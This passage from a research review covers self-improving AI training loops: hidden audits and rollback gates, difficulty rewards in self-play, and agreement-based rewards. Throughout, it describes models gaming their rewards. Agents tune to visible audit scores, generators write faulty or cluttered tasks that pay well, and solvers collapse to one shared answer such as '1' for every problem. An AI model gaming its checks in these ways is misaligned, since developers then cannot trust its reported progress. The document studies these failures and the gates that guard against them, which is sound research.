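Guo and colleagues also tested a version of the same audit that showed the agent its numerical scores after a rejection. Hiding the scores gave a better result for five models and an equal one for the sixth. The difference was largest for Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, which scored 35.1 with the audit scores hidden and 12.7 with them shown, a gap of 22.4 points that overstates the typical effect. Hiding the scores plausibly helps because an agent that sees them can tell which edits bring it closer to passing, and so tune its program to the audit instead of the game. A bare rejection gives it much less information,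 although repeated verdicts from one audit still reveal some.

### How much of the gain comes from rollback

The number of proposals could differ between conditions in these comparisons, so some of SEAL's advantage might have come from extra search. Guo and colleagues therefore ran a pilot on Breakout with four models and equal numbers of proposals. It included a third condition, which also rolled back rejected changes but used the agent's own tests to decide which changes to reject. The table gives final game scores, with the number of rejected proposals in brackets.

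| Model | Unprotected | Rollback judged by the agent's own tests | SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 12.2 (0) | 16.4 (6) | 16.2 (8) |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 9.9 (0) | 17.6 (7) | 20.8 (8) |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.3 (0) | 1.6 (0) | 2.5 (8) |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.5 (0) | 19.9 (3) | 22.0 (3) |
| Average | 7.7 | 13.9 | 15.4 |

SEAL's average is 7.7 points above the unprotected average. Rollback with the agent's own tests accounted for 6.2 of those points, about four fifths. The hidden audit added the remaining 1.5, though it added nothing for DeepSeek. SEAL's advantage for Gemini was 10.9 points here, compared with 22.1 in the main experiment.

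The unprotected runs rejected no proposals, so each new version replaced the last, whether it was better or worse. These runs had neither selection nor an outside judge, so a low score can't by itself show that selecting versions with the agent's tests would have worked badly.

MiniMax's tests did not separate good changes from bad ones. They rejected none of its proposals, while the hidden audit rejected eight. Rollback can't help if the tests never reject a change. But MiniMax had so few gains to lose that even SEAL raised its final score by only 1.2 points.

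*Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (Wang and Qi, 2026) treats the ability to undo a change and the quality of the judge as separate requirements. Wang and Qi tested rollback on an AI agent that handles airline customers. Restoring a saved copy of the agent's old instructions brought back its original behaviour, within the normal variation between runs, but having a model write a new edit to undo the change did not. While the changes were live, they altered the outcome of 17% of tasks beyond this variation, and no rollback could repair those outcomes.

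Wang and Qi argue that easy rollback can't make up for a weak judge, because the loop would just keep changing the agent without improving it. The averages from the Breakout pilot seem to count against this, since rollback did well with tests that agents had written for themselves. Those tests could probably still detect some differences between versions. They rejected between three and seven proposals for DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT-5.5, which account for nearly all of the gain.

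Rejecting proposals may also help regardless of how good the judge is. In a longer run with DeepSeek, SEAL accepted two early versions and then rejected all 19 later candidates, so stopping after the second acceptance would have produced the same final program. A control gate that rejected the same number of proposals at random would show how much of the benefit comes from judging well and how much from leaving a decent program alone.

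In *Parthenon Law* (2026), a paper on agents that do legal work, selection had a similarly large effect. On the ten hardest tasks, accuracy swung by several points from one version to the next and never settled. When the loop kept only the best version so far, accuracy rose steadily, from 45.3% to 55.8% for one agent. But a best-so-far score can't fall, so part of the rise may be luck.

### Few runs and wide ranges

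Most of the Atari results are averages of three runs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) found that papers in earlier Atari research often compared averages determined largely by chance, and it recommended reporting intervals. Guo and colleagues report the half-range, which is half the difference between the best and worst runs.

Outside Breakout, they compared SEAL with the unprotected loop in 12 combinations of model and game. SEAL did better in nine, equally well in two and worse in one. Some of the differences are large compared with the ranges:

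| Game and model | Unprotected | SEAL |
|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 204 ± 140 | 1092 ± 213 |
| Space Invaders, GPT-5.5 | 272 ± 49 | 640 ± 28 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, Gemini-3-Flash | 1572 ± 1652 | 1713 ± 763 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, GPT-5.5 | 779 ± 320 | 801 ± 410 |

The last two rows count among SEAL's nine wins, but they barely support it. Gemini's best and worst unprotected runs were 3,304 points apart. Ms. Pac-Man scores can't be negative, so the best run scored at least 3,304. Given SEAL's average and range, none of its three runs can have scored much above 2,700, so the best single result came from an unprotected run.

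The Pong results have no ranges and appear to come from single runs. With SEAL, Gemini improved from −16 to −4 and GPT-5.5 from −21 to −6, while DeepSeek and MiniMax scored −21 with or without it. A gate can only choose among the programs an agent writes, so it can stop the agent from discarding a good program but can't help if the agent never writes one.

### When the audit prefers the worse program

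The hidden audit is also a limited sample of games, so it can be wrong. In the longer DeepSeek run, the second version that SEAL accepted raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2, but the score in the hidden deployment games fell from 17.6 to 13.8. SEAL then rejected the 19 later candidates, whose audit scores were between 5.7 and 8.0. Rollback restores only the last accepted version, so SEAL could not return to the program that scored 17.6. The run stayed at 13.8, not far above the unprotected run's final score of 12.2.

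An outside judge can therefore make the same kind of error as the agent's own tests. *When Better Gets Worse* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studied fixed external tests that no agent had written or exploited. It examined 90 decisions about which update to deploy in simulated card games and other multi-agent settings. In 51 of them, the update that scored best on the test was not among the best choices once it was deployed and the other players responded to it. Nothing in Breakout adapts that way, so such responses can't explain SEAL's mistake.

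A proof in the same paper does apply to it. Suppose an audit ranks 100 programs by quality and makes only one mistake, swapping two neighbours. Its overall accuracy is excellent, but if the agent keeps proposing to replace the better of those two with the worse, the audit approves the change every time. A gate therefore has to be right about the particular changes the agent proposes, and good accuracy across all programs doesn't guarantee that.

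A gate can guard against chance errors by requiring stronger evidence. *SAGE* (2026) points out that an average score can hide tasks where the new version does worse, and that picking the candidate with the best average on a small test set favours lucky candidates. Its gate compares the old and new versions task by task, penalises losses more heavily than it rewards wins, and accepts a change only when the wins reliably outweigh the losses. The benefit was largest where an ordinary gate let through the most regressions.

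Lu gives a stricter rule. Test both versions on m fresh cases, where the difference in score on each case lies between −1 and 1, and accept the new version only if the average difference is greater than

τ + b + √(2 ln(1/δ)/m)

Here τ is the improvement the developer wants, b is an allowance for differences between the test and real use, and δ is the acceptable risk of wrongly accepting a new version. Suppose the new version either wins or loses each of 16 games, δ is 5%, and τ and b are both zero. The average must then exceed 0.61, which takes at least 13 wins. If the two versions were equally good, the new one would win that many games only about 1% of the time.

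SEAL's slack works in the opposite direction by accepting a new version that scores slightly worse. Lu's rule guards better against bad changes but would reject many small improvements. It also depends on b, which can't be determined from the test results. If the audit favours the wrong kind of program, running more games only makes the wrong answer look more certain.

The agent can sometimes apply this caution itself. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) describes an agent that edits itself overnight, tests each edit, and can ask for confirmation on a reserved set of tasks. On one night, its own tests showed an improvement, but never by more than two standard errors. The reserved tasks didn't confirm the improvement, and the agent withdrew the edit, explaining that it had fitted the change to the tasks it was tuning on. On the night it kept an edit, five of its tests had shown a clear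 improvement and none had shown a decline before it asked for confirmation. The agent used a 27-billion-parameter model, and smaller models from the same family kept no edits under the same procedure.

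## Why rewarding difficult tests produces faulty ones

The obvious way to stop a generator from writing easy tests is to reward it for tasks that the solver fails. Most such rewards depend on the solver's pass rate, p, the share of its attempts that the scorer marks correct.

### Rewards for difficulty

The simplest reward for writing a question is 1 − p, where p is the fraction of attempts that answer it correctly. *Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) used this reward to train a model that answers questions by searching a collection of documents. The same model writes the questions, and it earns 0.75 for a question that it then answers correctly in a quarter of its attempts. *J-Zero* (2026) uses the same formula but replaces p with a judge model's average score.

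Under this reward, an impossible task earns the most, because p is 0. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, closed that loophole. In their coding self-play, the generator earns

- 0 if p = 0 or p = 1;
- 1 − p otherwise.

They reasoned that a task teaches little when every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. Wei and colleagues' reward for planting bugs has the same shape with different numbers.

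Other rewards are highest when p is near the middle of its range. *SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) uses 1 − 2|p − ½|, which is 1 when p is one half and falls to 0 when p is 0 or 1. Its tasks are open-ended, such as writing a summary or a plan, so p is the average score on a checklist that a judge model writes for each task. *Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026) trains models to call software tools, such as a flight search, with the right details. Its generator earns the full difficulty reward when p is between 0.25 and 0.75, gradually less outside that range, and nothing if no attempt matches the answer key.

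### Why the pass rate can't identify a broken task

All these rewards depend only on p, so two tasks with the same pass rate get the same reward, whatever caused the failures. The table shows the rewards when the solver makes eight attempts.

| Attempts that match the key | Possible sound task | Possible faulty task | 1 − p | 1 − p, with 0 at both ends | Peak at ½ | Full reward from ¼ to ¾ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
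| 0 | Too hard for the solver | Wrong key | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Hard | Wrong key, matched by luck | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| 4 | Moderately hard | Two defensible answers | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | Easy | Key that repeats the solver's mistake | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.11 |

Suppose the generator writes a sum whose answer is 12 but records 14 as the key. In eight attempts, the solver answers 12 seven times and 14 once. Under the rule in *Absolute Zero*, the generator would receive a reward of 0.875 for this task, but only 0.5 for a sound task that the solver gets right half the time. The scorer also rewards the solver's one wrong answer, so training makes that mistake more likely.

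Rewards that peak when the solver's success rate, p, is ½ are lower for a lucky match but reach their maximum for some ambiguous questions. A solver could reasonably answer three or four when asked how many days there are between Monday and Friday. If its attempts split evenly between the two answers and the key contains one of them, p is ½.

A random key can pay as well as any sound task. If each attempt has a chance r of matching the key, the average reward under the rule in *Absolute Zero*, with eight independent attempts, is

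(1 − r) − (1 − r)<sup>8</sup>

The second term removes the reward for tasks that no attempt matches. When the solver guesses among four options and the key is random, r is ¼ and the average reward is 0.65, which is also the highest average any task can get, to two decimal places. More attempts would measure p more accurately but wouldn't expose the fault, because the faulty task really has that pass rate.

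The problem grows as the solver improves. Suppose 10 of every 100 tasks have wrong answer keys, and the solver matches each wrong key in one attempt out of eight. When the solver passes 50% of its attempts at the 90 sound tasks, the faulty tasks account for about 16% of the generator's total reward. When it passes 90%, they account for 49%, though their number has not changed. Training then pushes the generator towards faulty tasks, which are also easier to write than sound tasks at the edge of the solver's ability.

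### Physics tasks with partial credit

In *PhysEvolve*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found a version of this problem when they audited a simple self-play system for physics. In that system, a model proposes a scene, a simulator works out how the objects move, and the model answers questions about the motion. The scorer gives partial credit for answers close to the simulator's. The generator's reward is 1 − 2|a − ½|, where a is the average score over several attempts.

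Over 100 rounds, predictions of what would happen next scored 0.373 on average, and none matched exactly. A task with that average would earn the generator 0.746, but it would earn nothing if only exact matches counted. Questions that asked the model to work backwards from the motion averaged 0.664, with 6.6% exact matches, and questions about physical parameters averaged 0.787, with 5.4% exact matches.

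An exact match is a strict standard for a position or a speed, so these figures alone don't prove that the answers were useless. The answers themselves are stronger evidence. More than 700 gave a starting velocity of zero, and 145 gave the middle value from the list of possible parameters. The model had found stock answers that earned partial credit, and the reward counted the resulting scores as a sign of useful difficulty.

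On outside benchmarks, the simple system lowered the base model's score on PhysBench from 52.9% to 52.4% but raised its score on CausalPhys, a benchmark of real-world videos, from 53.9% to 55.8%. Hu and colleagues' improved system reached only 54.5% on CausalPhys, although each result comes from a single training run.

The improved system uses multiple-choice questions and has the simulator determine the correct option. It discards questions that have more than one valid answer or depend on small differences, such as speeds within 0.3 metres per second of each other. The generator now earns reward mainly for producing varied scenes that work physically, while the solver's accuracy affects how often the system practises each type of question.

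This design can still treat questions as usefully difficult when the solver is only guessing. The system weights each type of question by 4a(1 − a), where a is now the solver's accuracy. A solver that guesses among four options is right about 25% of the time, which gives the question type three quarters of the maximum weight. The answer keys are correct, but the system may spend much of its practice on questions the solver can't yet learn from.

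### Answer keys that get worse

The simulator supplied correct answers, but the self-play system in *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) has no outside source of them. The solver answers each question several times, and the system treats its most common answer as correct.

*Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) gives the generator's reward in that system as 1 − 2|m − ½|, where m is the share of attempts that give the most common answer. The reward is highest when only half the attempts agree and zero when they all agree. It therefore steers the generator towards questions on which the solver is unsure, where a vote among the solver's answers is less likely to produce the correct answer key. The paper objects that this reward measures the solver's confusion, which is a poor guide to what a task can teach.

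*AERO* (2026) measured the accuracy of answer keys chosen by majority vote as a generator moved to harder questions. Accuracy fell to 35% over five rounds of training. The labelling method *AERO* proposes also became less accurate, but remained much more accurate than majority vote. These figures come from one model in a different training system, so the accuracy of the keys in *R-Zero* may not have fallen as far.

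Models can still learn when some answer keys are wrong, at least at first. *R-Zero* reports that one model gained 6.49 points on maths benchmarks after three rounds. The model could improve even as the keys became less accurate, because keys that are right most of the time can still reward good reasoning more often than bad.

### Useless problems with a perfect checker

Correct answer keys don't fully solve the problem either. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained models to prove theorems in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A false theorem has no proof, so its pass rate is 0 and the generator gets no reward for it. If an attempt passes, the theorem is true and the proof is valid.

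The aim was to solve as many of 3,323 fixed problems as possible. In each round, the generator received every unsolved problem and wrote a simpler, related one for each. The solver then attempted every problem, old and new, eight times. The generator's reward for difficulty was 1 − p, but zero if every attempt failed or if the problem was among the 30% that were easiest for the solver.

When the generator was trained on this reward alone, it eventually wrote long, convoluted theorems whose conclusions joined many statements with "or". Fewer than 10% of the original problems had such conclusions, but the share rose above 80% in the generated problems, whose conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length. A proof of "A or B or C" needs to establish only one of the three, so the extra statements plausibly made the problems harder to search through without requiring any new mathematics.

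The generator was also producing more problems that the solver could solve. This would have looked like an improvement, but the extra problems didn't help the solver with the original 3,323.

Bailey and colleagues responded by adding a third copy of the model, the Guide, which scores each new problem for clarity and for relevance to the unsolved one. The generator's reward is the difficulty reward multiplied by the Guide's score. If the Guide scores a cluttered problem 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, a reward of 0.875 falls to 0.0875. With the Guide, the length of the conclusions and the share containing "or" stayed close to those of the original problems.

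The Guide depended on human judgement. During a long test run, the researchers read the generated problems, identified flaws and rewrote the Guide's instructions to penalise them. The Guide's weights stayed fixed afterwards. The researchers expect a fixed Guide won't be enough for the hardest problems, because the kinds of problem that help the solver will change as the solver improves.

The Guide had little effect on the original problems. Curves fitted to the results level off at 67.1% solved with the Guide and 65.5% without it, and the researchers treat differences below 1.1% with caution. Showing the generator the unsolved problems seems to have mattered more. Without the Guide, self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning on the original set when the generator wasn't shown those problems, but did substantially better when it was, even though the generated theorems degenerated.

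Freezing the generator prevented the drift, but the solver soon learned most of what it could from the fixed generator's problems. In another experiment, a different training method made the solver's attempts at each problem nearly identical. The solver then got most problems right either every time or never, so the difficulty reward was usually zero and the generator had almost nothing to learn from.

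*CompassPlay* (2026) replaces the difficulty reward with a reward for tasks that, when trained on, would change the solver's weights in a similar direction to training on reference problems. This gave better average results than the method in *Absolute Zero* on coding and maths. However, when the references were the solver's own Lean proofs, the generator could learn to copy the ones it saw, so the researchers had to add a novelty reward to reduce the copying.

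### Checks in systems that kept improving

Several systems that reward difficulty report steady gains, and all of them also check the tasks. *Search Self-play* has the greatest need for checks, because its reward of 1 − p pays the most for impossible questions. It uses four:

- The system starts with an answer from a public dataset, and the generator writes a question to fit it.
- Simple rules reject questions that are empty, very short, contain the answer or were written without a search.
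- The solver receives the documents that the generator found and must answer correctly from them, without searching.
- Four unrelated documents are mixed in with the relevant ones.

The document check supplements the pass rate by testing the same question under easier conditions. Giving the solver the right documents makes a hard but sound question answerable, but usually doesn't help with a broken one. The unrelated documents expose questions that make sense only within a small set of documents. For example, if the generator has found five biographies, "Who is the earliest-born individual?" has a clear answer among those five people but not in a search of the whole collection.

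Lu and colleagues tested this check on a model that, before self-play, averaged 48.2 on three general-knowledge benchmarks and 36.5 on four benchmarks that require combining several facts. The table compares versions of the training.

| Training | General knowledge | Combining facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2 | 36.5 |
| Self-play without the document check | 49.5 | 36.7 |
| With the check, no unrelated documents | 58.5 | 38.2 |
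| With the check, four unrelated documents | 60.0 | 41.6 |
| With the check, seven unrelated documents | 57.8 | 35.9 |

Almost all the improvement disappeared without the document check. Adding too many unrelated documents also hurt the results, probably because the solver then failed the check on some sound questions. The researchers chose four documents using these same benchmarks, so the best result may be slightly too favourable.

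During training, the solver's success rate on generated questions rose, then dipped. Lu and colleagues take the dip as evidence that the generator had learned to write harder questions. An increase in faulty questions would cause the same dip, so the gains on outside benchmarks are better evidence that the training worked.

In *Tool-R0*, the generator writes the request, the list of available tools and the correct tool call, which serves as the answer key. Automatic checks reward it for using a readable format, choosing a tool from the list, including every required detail, and using details that appear in the request. If the request is for a flight to Oslo and the key says Bergen, the generator loses part of the reward. The current solver also rates how well the request and the key fit together. Before the solver trains on the tasks, the system removes near-duplicates and keeps only tasks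 where the solver's repeated answers agree with the key. This last filter can remove many wrong keys, but it misses those that repeat the solver's own mistakes.

A model with 1.5 billion parameters raised its average score on five outside benchmarks from 24.9 to 47.8. Without the difficulty reward it still reached 43.5, so about four fifths of the gain didn't depend on rewarding difficulty. The average fell much further, to 30.4, when the generator and solver shared one set of weights. Sharing weights isn't always harmful, since *Search Self-play* and *Absolute Zero* both do it and report large gains.

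*Absolute Zero* avoids most wrong answer keys by running each generated program in Python and recording the output as the answer. The program must finish without an error, avoid a list of unsafe packages and give the same output twice. Two matching runs don't guarantee that a program is consistent, since one with two equally likely outputs would pass half the time. In one type of task, the solver reconstructs a program from examples and a description written by the generator, and nothing checks that the description is accurate. The checks also don't measure whether a program is worth understanding, so they wouldn't exclude clutter like that in the Lean problems.

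In *SCOPE*, a judge with fixed weights rejects tasks that refer to things the solver couldn't identify, or that have nothing to do with the source document. Kwan and colleagues found that without these checks the generator wrote generic tasks unrelated to the document. With them, average scores on eight open-ended benchmarks rose after each of three rounds for all three models tested.

That design still has a weakness. An average score of ½ could mean that half the responses met every item on the checklist and the rest met none, or that every response met the same half of the items. The generator earns the maximum reward either way, but in the second case every response gets the same score, so the solver can't use the checklist to tell its better responses from its worse ones.

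These systems differ in their models, tasks and rewards as well as their checks, so comparing them can't show which part kept them stable. Pu and colleagues' controlled comparison of gates and rewards is better suited to that question.

### Short runs and late failures

Most of the stable results come from short runs. *Search Self-play* trained for 150 to 200 steps, or at most about 51,000 questions. The main experiments in *Tool-R0* trained the solver on 2,000 tasks in each of three rounds, and *SCOPE* used three rounds of 20 steps for each role.

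The Lean generator took much longer to degenerate. Bailey and colleagues place the change at about 4 million attempts by the solver, or roughly 125 rounds into a run of about 200. By then the generator had written more than 100,000 problems. They say they saw the failure only because they trained for longer than earlier studies had. Steps in different systems aren't equivalent, so *Search Self-play* wouldn't necessarily fail at a similar point. But a 200-step run is weak evidence about what would happen after 2,000 steps. Failures can also come early, as they did in the physics audit and the five rounds of *AERO*.

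The few results from longer training are mixed. In *Absolute Zero*, models with 7 and 14 billion parameters were still improving on tests similar to their training tasks after 200 steps, while a model with 3 billion appeared to level off. When Acikgoz and colleagues extended their training to five rounds, the smaller models typically peaked around the third round and then levelled off or got worse, while the largest, with 3 billion parameters, kept improving.

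Acikgoz and colleagues suggest that the smaller models had reached the limits of what they could learn. A growing share of faulty tasks could produce the same curve, and benchmark scores alone can't distinguish the two explanations. Manually checking a sample of the answer keys from each round would help tell them apart.

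## When agreement between answers replaces correctness

*R-Zero* takes its answer key from a vote among the solver's own answers. A loop can also skip the key and reward each answer for matching the solver's other answers to the same question. This method is attractive for problems that have no checker, because nobody has to know the right answer. It can work because a language model's mistakes tend to vary, so its most common answer is usually right more often than a single attempt. But training on agreement can break the link between agreement and correctness that the method relies on.

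### How an agreement reward works

The scorer collects several answers to one question and gives each a reward equal to the share of answers that match it. Pu and colleagues collect 16, so an answer that appears k times earns k/16. The table shows four possible outcomes.

| Sixteen answers | Reward for each right answer | Reward for each wrong answer | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 right | 1 | – | 1 |
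| 16 wrong and identical | – | 1 | 1 |
| 8 right, 8 wrong and all different | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 5 right, 8 wrong and identical, 3 wrong and all different | 0.31 | 0.5 for the shared answer, 0.06 for the others | 0.36 |

The training algorithm compares each reward with the average for that question and makes above-average answers more likely. In the third row, this makes the right answer more likely. In the fourth row, the right answer earns less than the average, so training makes it less likely and the shared mistake more likely. Once all 16 answers agree, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing more from that question, even if the answer is wrong.

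If the solver gives answer a with probability p<sub>a</sub>, the average reward over many samples is about

Σ p<sub>a</sub><sup>2</sup>

This sum reaches its maximum of 1 when the solver always gives the same answer. The formula contains nothing about which answer is right.

A common variant gives a reward of 1 to every answer that matches the most common one and 0 to the rest. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) show that each full round of optimisation on this reward multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e<sup>1/β</sup>, where β is the strength of a penalty for changing the model. With β = 1, a majority answer that starts with 40% of the attempts rises to 64% after one round, 83% after two and 93% after three. A real training step covers only part of a full round. The paper concludes that the share approaches 100%, provided that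 the majority answer stays the same and training keeps raising its share. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) reaches the same conclusion and adds that the result is reward hacking whenever the majority answer is wrong.

This analysis treats each question separately and, on its own, predicts that accuracy will plateau. Suppose a solver's single attempts are right 35% of the time and its majority answers are right on 45% of the questions. If training makes the solver always give its majority answer, accuracy on those questions rises to 45% and stays there. Accuracy can fall only if the solver abandons majority answers that were right.

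A solver rewarded for agreement between its answers can earn the full reward by giving the same answer to every question, because one set of weights produces all the answers. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) point this out in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* and note that this may be easier to learn than mathematics. After 1,200 training steps, their solver gave the final answer 1 to every problem, along with incoherent text. Such a solver scores higher on agreement than one that is right nine times in ten and makes varied mistakes.

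### Seven versions of one self-play loop

Those experiments used existing maths problems. Pu and colleagues studied agreement rewards in a full self-play loop, where the tasks change too. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, in both roles. The generator writes a short Python function, an input and the output it expects. The solver predicts the output. Running the function gives the true output, and the researchers varied which parts of the loop could use it:

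- The solver's reward is either 1 for matching the true output or the share of its 16 answers that agree.
- The generator's reward is the share of eight new attempts that fail, judged against either the true output or the output the generator claimed.
- The validity gate, when on, admits a task only if the program runs and gives the same output twice. When it is off, any response in a readable format gets in.

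The gate never shows the solver the right answer. It only ensures that the question has a stable one.

Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a small artificial language with two whole-number variables, 15 operators (such as ADD and MAX) and a single whole number as output. The language was new to the base model, and its expressions can't have ambiguous outputs. The table gives the model's accuracy in both settings, which started at about 0.14 in Python and 0.53 in the artificial language.

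| Gate | Generator judged against | Solver rewarded for | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | True output | True output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | True output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Its own claim | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | True output | True output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Its own claim | True output | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | True output | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
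| Off | Its own claim | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

In Python, the gate mattered far more than the rewards. A solver that never received a reward based on the truth came within 4 points of one that always did, as long as the gate was in place, while all four solvers trained without the gate finished below 1%. The same split appeared on two other kinds of test, finding an input that produces a given output and writing code. The researchers didn't run the eighth combination, which pairs the gate with a generator judged against its own claims and a solver rewarded for true outputs.

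The results in the artificial language are less clear-cut. Each run's test had 150 expressions, so the standard error is about 4 percentage points. The gated runs, at 0.60 to 0.63, are therefore hard to distinguish from the ungated run that reached 0.58. The falls to 0.38 and 0.18, both in runs with an agreement reward and no gate, are too large to be sampling error in the test.

### Why faulty tasks do so much damage

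Pu and colleagues tracked the intrinsic-grounded gap, the difference between how much the solver's answers agreed with each other and how often they were correct. In the two ungated Python runs with agreement rewards, the gap rose to about 1.0 within roughly 200 steps, meaning the answers agreed almost perfectly but were almost never correct.

Faulty tasks may do little harm at first, since a solver with no right answer to find should give scattered answers and earn low rewards. But Pu and colleagues found that once the solver had settled on a false consensus, faulty tasks earned higher agreement rewards than sound ones. Suppose a program prints a set of words, which Python may list in a different order on each run. No single output is correct, so the solver's answers can agree only if it falls into a habit, such as always using alphabetical order. On a sound task, trying to work out the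 answer can still pull the solver away from such habits.

Faulty tasks also ruined the Python runs in which the solver had to match the true output. Without the gate, the generator wrote programs whose outputs depended on random ordering, how Python displays decimal numbers, or side effects. The scorer then compared the solver's prediction with only one of several possible outputs, so careful reasoning no longer reliably earned a reward. The generator also earned more difficulty reward for such programs. In the artificial language, every valid expression has exactly one output, which rules out this ambiguity even without the gate. Solvers rewarded for true outputs in that language stayed near their starting accuracy.

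Uninformative rewards explain why the Python solvers stopped learning, but they don't fully explain why accuracy fell from 0.14 to below 0.01, since a model that learns nothing should stay near 0.14. Training on the faulty tasks probably taught the solvers something harmful, such as a form of answer that suits only those tasks, but the experiment doesn't identify what.

### The grounded proposer paradox

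In the ungated Python runs with agreement rewards, the solver collapsed in fewer steps when the generator's reward used the true outputs than when it used the generator's own claims. This is surprising because judging the generator against true outputs sounds like a safeguard. Pu and colleagues call the result the Grounded Proposer Paradox, where "proposer" means the generator and "grounded" means that its reward depends on the true output.

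They attribute this to the kind of program each generator writes. A generator judged against the truth concentrates on clean, well-structured programs, where the solver's answers can most easily come to agree. The solver then learns to give matching answers sooner, but nothing rewards it for giving correct ones.

The explanation doesn't fit well with the other results. The gated runs admitted only programs with stable outputs, and those solvers didn't collapse, so clean programs can't be enough to cause the failure. Pu and colleagues also report that the same generator reward produced ambiguous programs when the solver had to match true outputs. Another possible explanation is that a generator judged against its own claims can defeat the solver by attaching a wrong output to a good program. This doesn't work when the generator is judged against the truth, so the reward then pushes it more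 towards programs with unstable outputs, which could also speed up the collapse.

The paradox concerns speed, since both Python runs ended near zero. In the artificial language, the run whose generator used the truth finished at 0.38, compared with 0.18 for the other run. Each result appears to come from a single run, so the difference in speed may not be reliable. Still, the finding is a reason to doubt that giving the generator better information will protect a solver whose own reward doesn't depend on the truth.

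### What happens when the gate leaks

Because a real gate will make some mistakes, Pu and colleagues tested gates that admit each invalid task with probability ε, the leak rate. They rewarded the solver for agreement, used the generator's own claims for its pass rate, and trained with seven leak rates from 0 to 1.

| Leak rate | What happened in Python |
|---|---|
| 0 | Training gap 0.16; accuracy on output prediction 0.674 |
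| 5% | Training gap 0.44; accuracy 0.668 |
| 20% | Accuracy 0.651 |
| 40% | Accuracy 0.004; average over a mixed set of tests 0.329, compared with 0.313 before training |
| 70% | Mixed average 0.305, compared with 0.316 before training |

At a leak rate of 5%, the gap between agreement and correctness during training nearly tripled, while test accuracy barely changed. Between 20% and 40%, the solver lost almost all its ability to predict outputs, the skill it was training on. The mixed average was still slightly above its starting level at that point because it also included easier tests and tests of other skills, so a team that watched only the average would have missed the failure.

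The share of invalid tasks in the training pool depends on both the gate's leak rate and how many invalid tasks the generator writes. Suppose 40 of 100 proposed tasks are invalid. A gate that leaks 5% of invalid tasks admits two of them along with the 60 valid tasks, so about 3% of the admitted tasks are invalid. If the generator later writes 90 invalid tasks per 100, the same gate admits four or five of them with only 10 valid ones, and the invalid share rises to about 31%. With a 40% leak, the share would rise from 21% to 78%. Pu and colleagues describe a feedback loop of this kind, in which invalid tasks that enter the pool change what the generator writes next. They contrast it with training on fixed tasks, where models tolerate more noise in the scoring.

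They also tested whether a leak does less harm once the solver is competent. They kept the gate strict for 150 steps and then allowed a 5% leak. At step 450, accuracy on output prediction was 0.420, compared with 0.674 under a strict gate. At step 500, it was 0.481, compared with 0.686.

This result is hard to reconcile with the earlier one. A 5% leak from the first step lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, while the same leak introduced later lowered it by about 20. Later leaks may be more harmful, but large differences between runs could also explain the gap. If runs vary that much, single runs can't show whether accuracy starts to fail at a leak rate of 20%, 30% or 40%. The collapse at high leak rates is too large for variation between runs to cast much doubt on it.

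A strict gate gave the best results on both measures, but it didn't keep the loop improving. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the generator's proposals entered the pool. In the run where both roles used true outputs, the solver learned quickly for about 160 steps, then improved more slowly by practising on old tasks until about step 440, when it stopped improving. Admitting more invalid tasks didn't help, and Pu and colleagues suggest adding tasks from outside the loop instead.

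### Why sound questions may not be enough

Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict gate is enough for stability under every reward they tested. Their evidence comes from one small model, runs of at most 700 steps, and tasks where software can run the question and record its output. A gate that runs a program twice has no direct equivalent for a customer-service conversation or a legal memo. Another model could judge whether such a task is well formed, but its errors might resemble the solver's.

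The maths experiments give a stronger reason for caution. Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on existing competition problems with definite answers, the kind a validity gate is meant to admit. The model wrote 32 solutions to each problem and was rewarded for matching the most common answer. On DAPO, a collection of 17,398 problems, its accuracy on separate tests at first rose about as fast as it did with true answers. Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while training on true answers kept improving the model. The peak was about 75% of the accuracy that training on true answers eventually reached.

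He et al. found the same rise and fall with a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They tried five rewards based on the model's own outputs and varied the main training settings, but nearly all the runs eventually got worse. Even with the most stable settings they found, the solver collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems.

A gate can therefore remove one cause of collapse while identical answers still earn the highest reward. Several differences might explain why the gated Python solvers didn't collapse. They may not have trained long enough. Their tasks may have been easier than competition mathematics, and Shafayat and colleagues found that easier problems delay the collapse. The supply of new tasks also ran out, whereas Shafayat and colleagues suspect that a steady flow of new problems leads a solver to give one answer to everything. Running the gated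 loop for several thousand steps, with new valid tasks throughout, would test these explanations.

### When agreement is a usable signal

The two maths studies agree on much of the answer.

| Condition | Shafayat and colleagues | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Early training | About as good as true answers | As good as true answers, sometimes better |
| Few problems | No collapse on a test of 30 problems | No collapse in 600 steps on 32 or 128 problems; collapse on 512 or more |
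| Problems the model can already handle | No collapse in three passes through the easiest third of DAPO | Models last longer if their confident answers tend to be right |
| More stable training | An answer key from the original model prevents the collapse | Better settings only delay the collapse |

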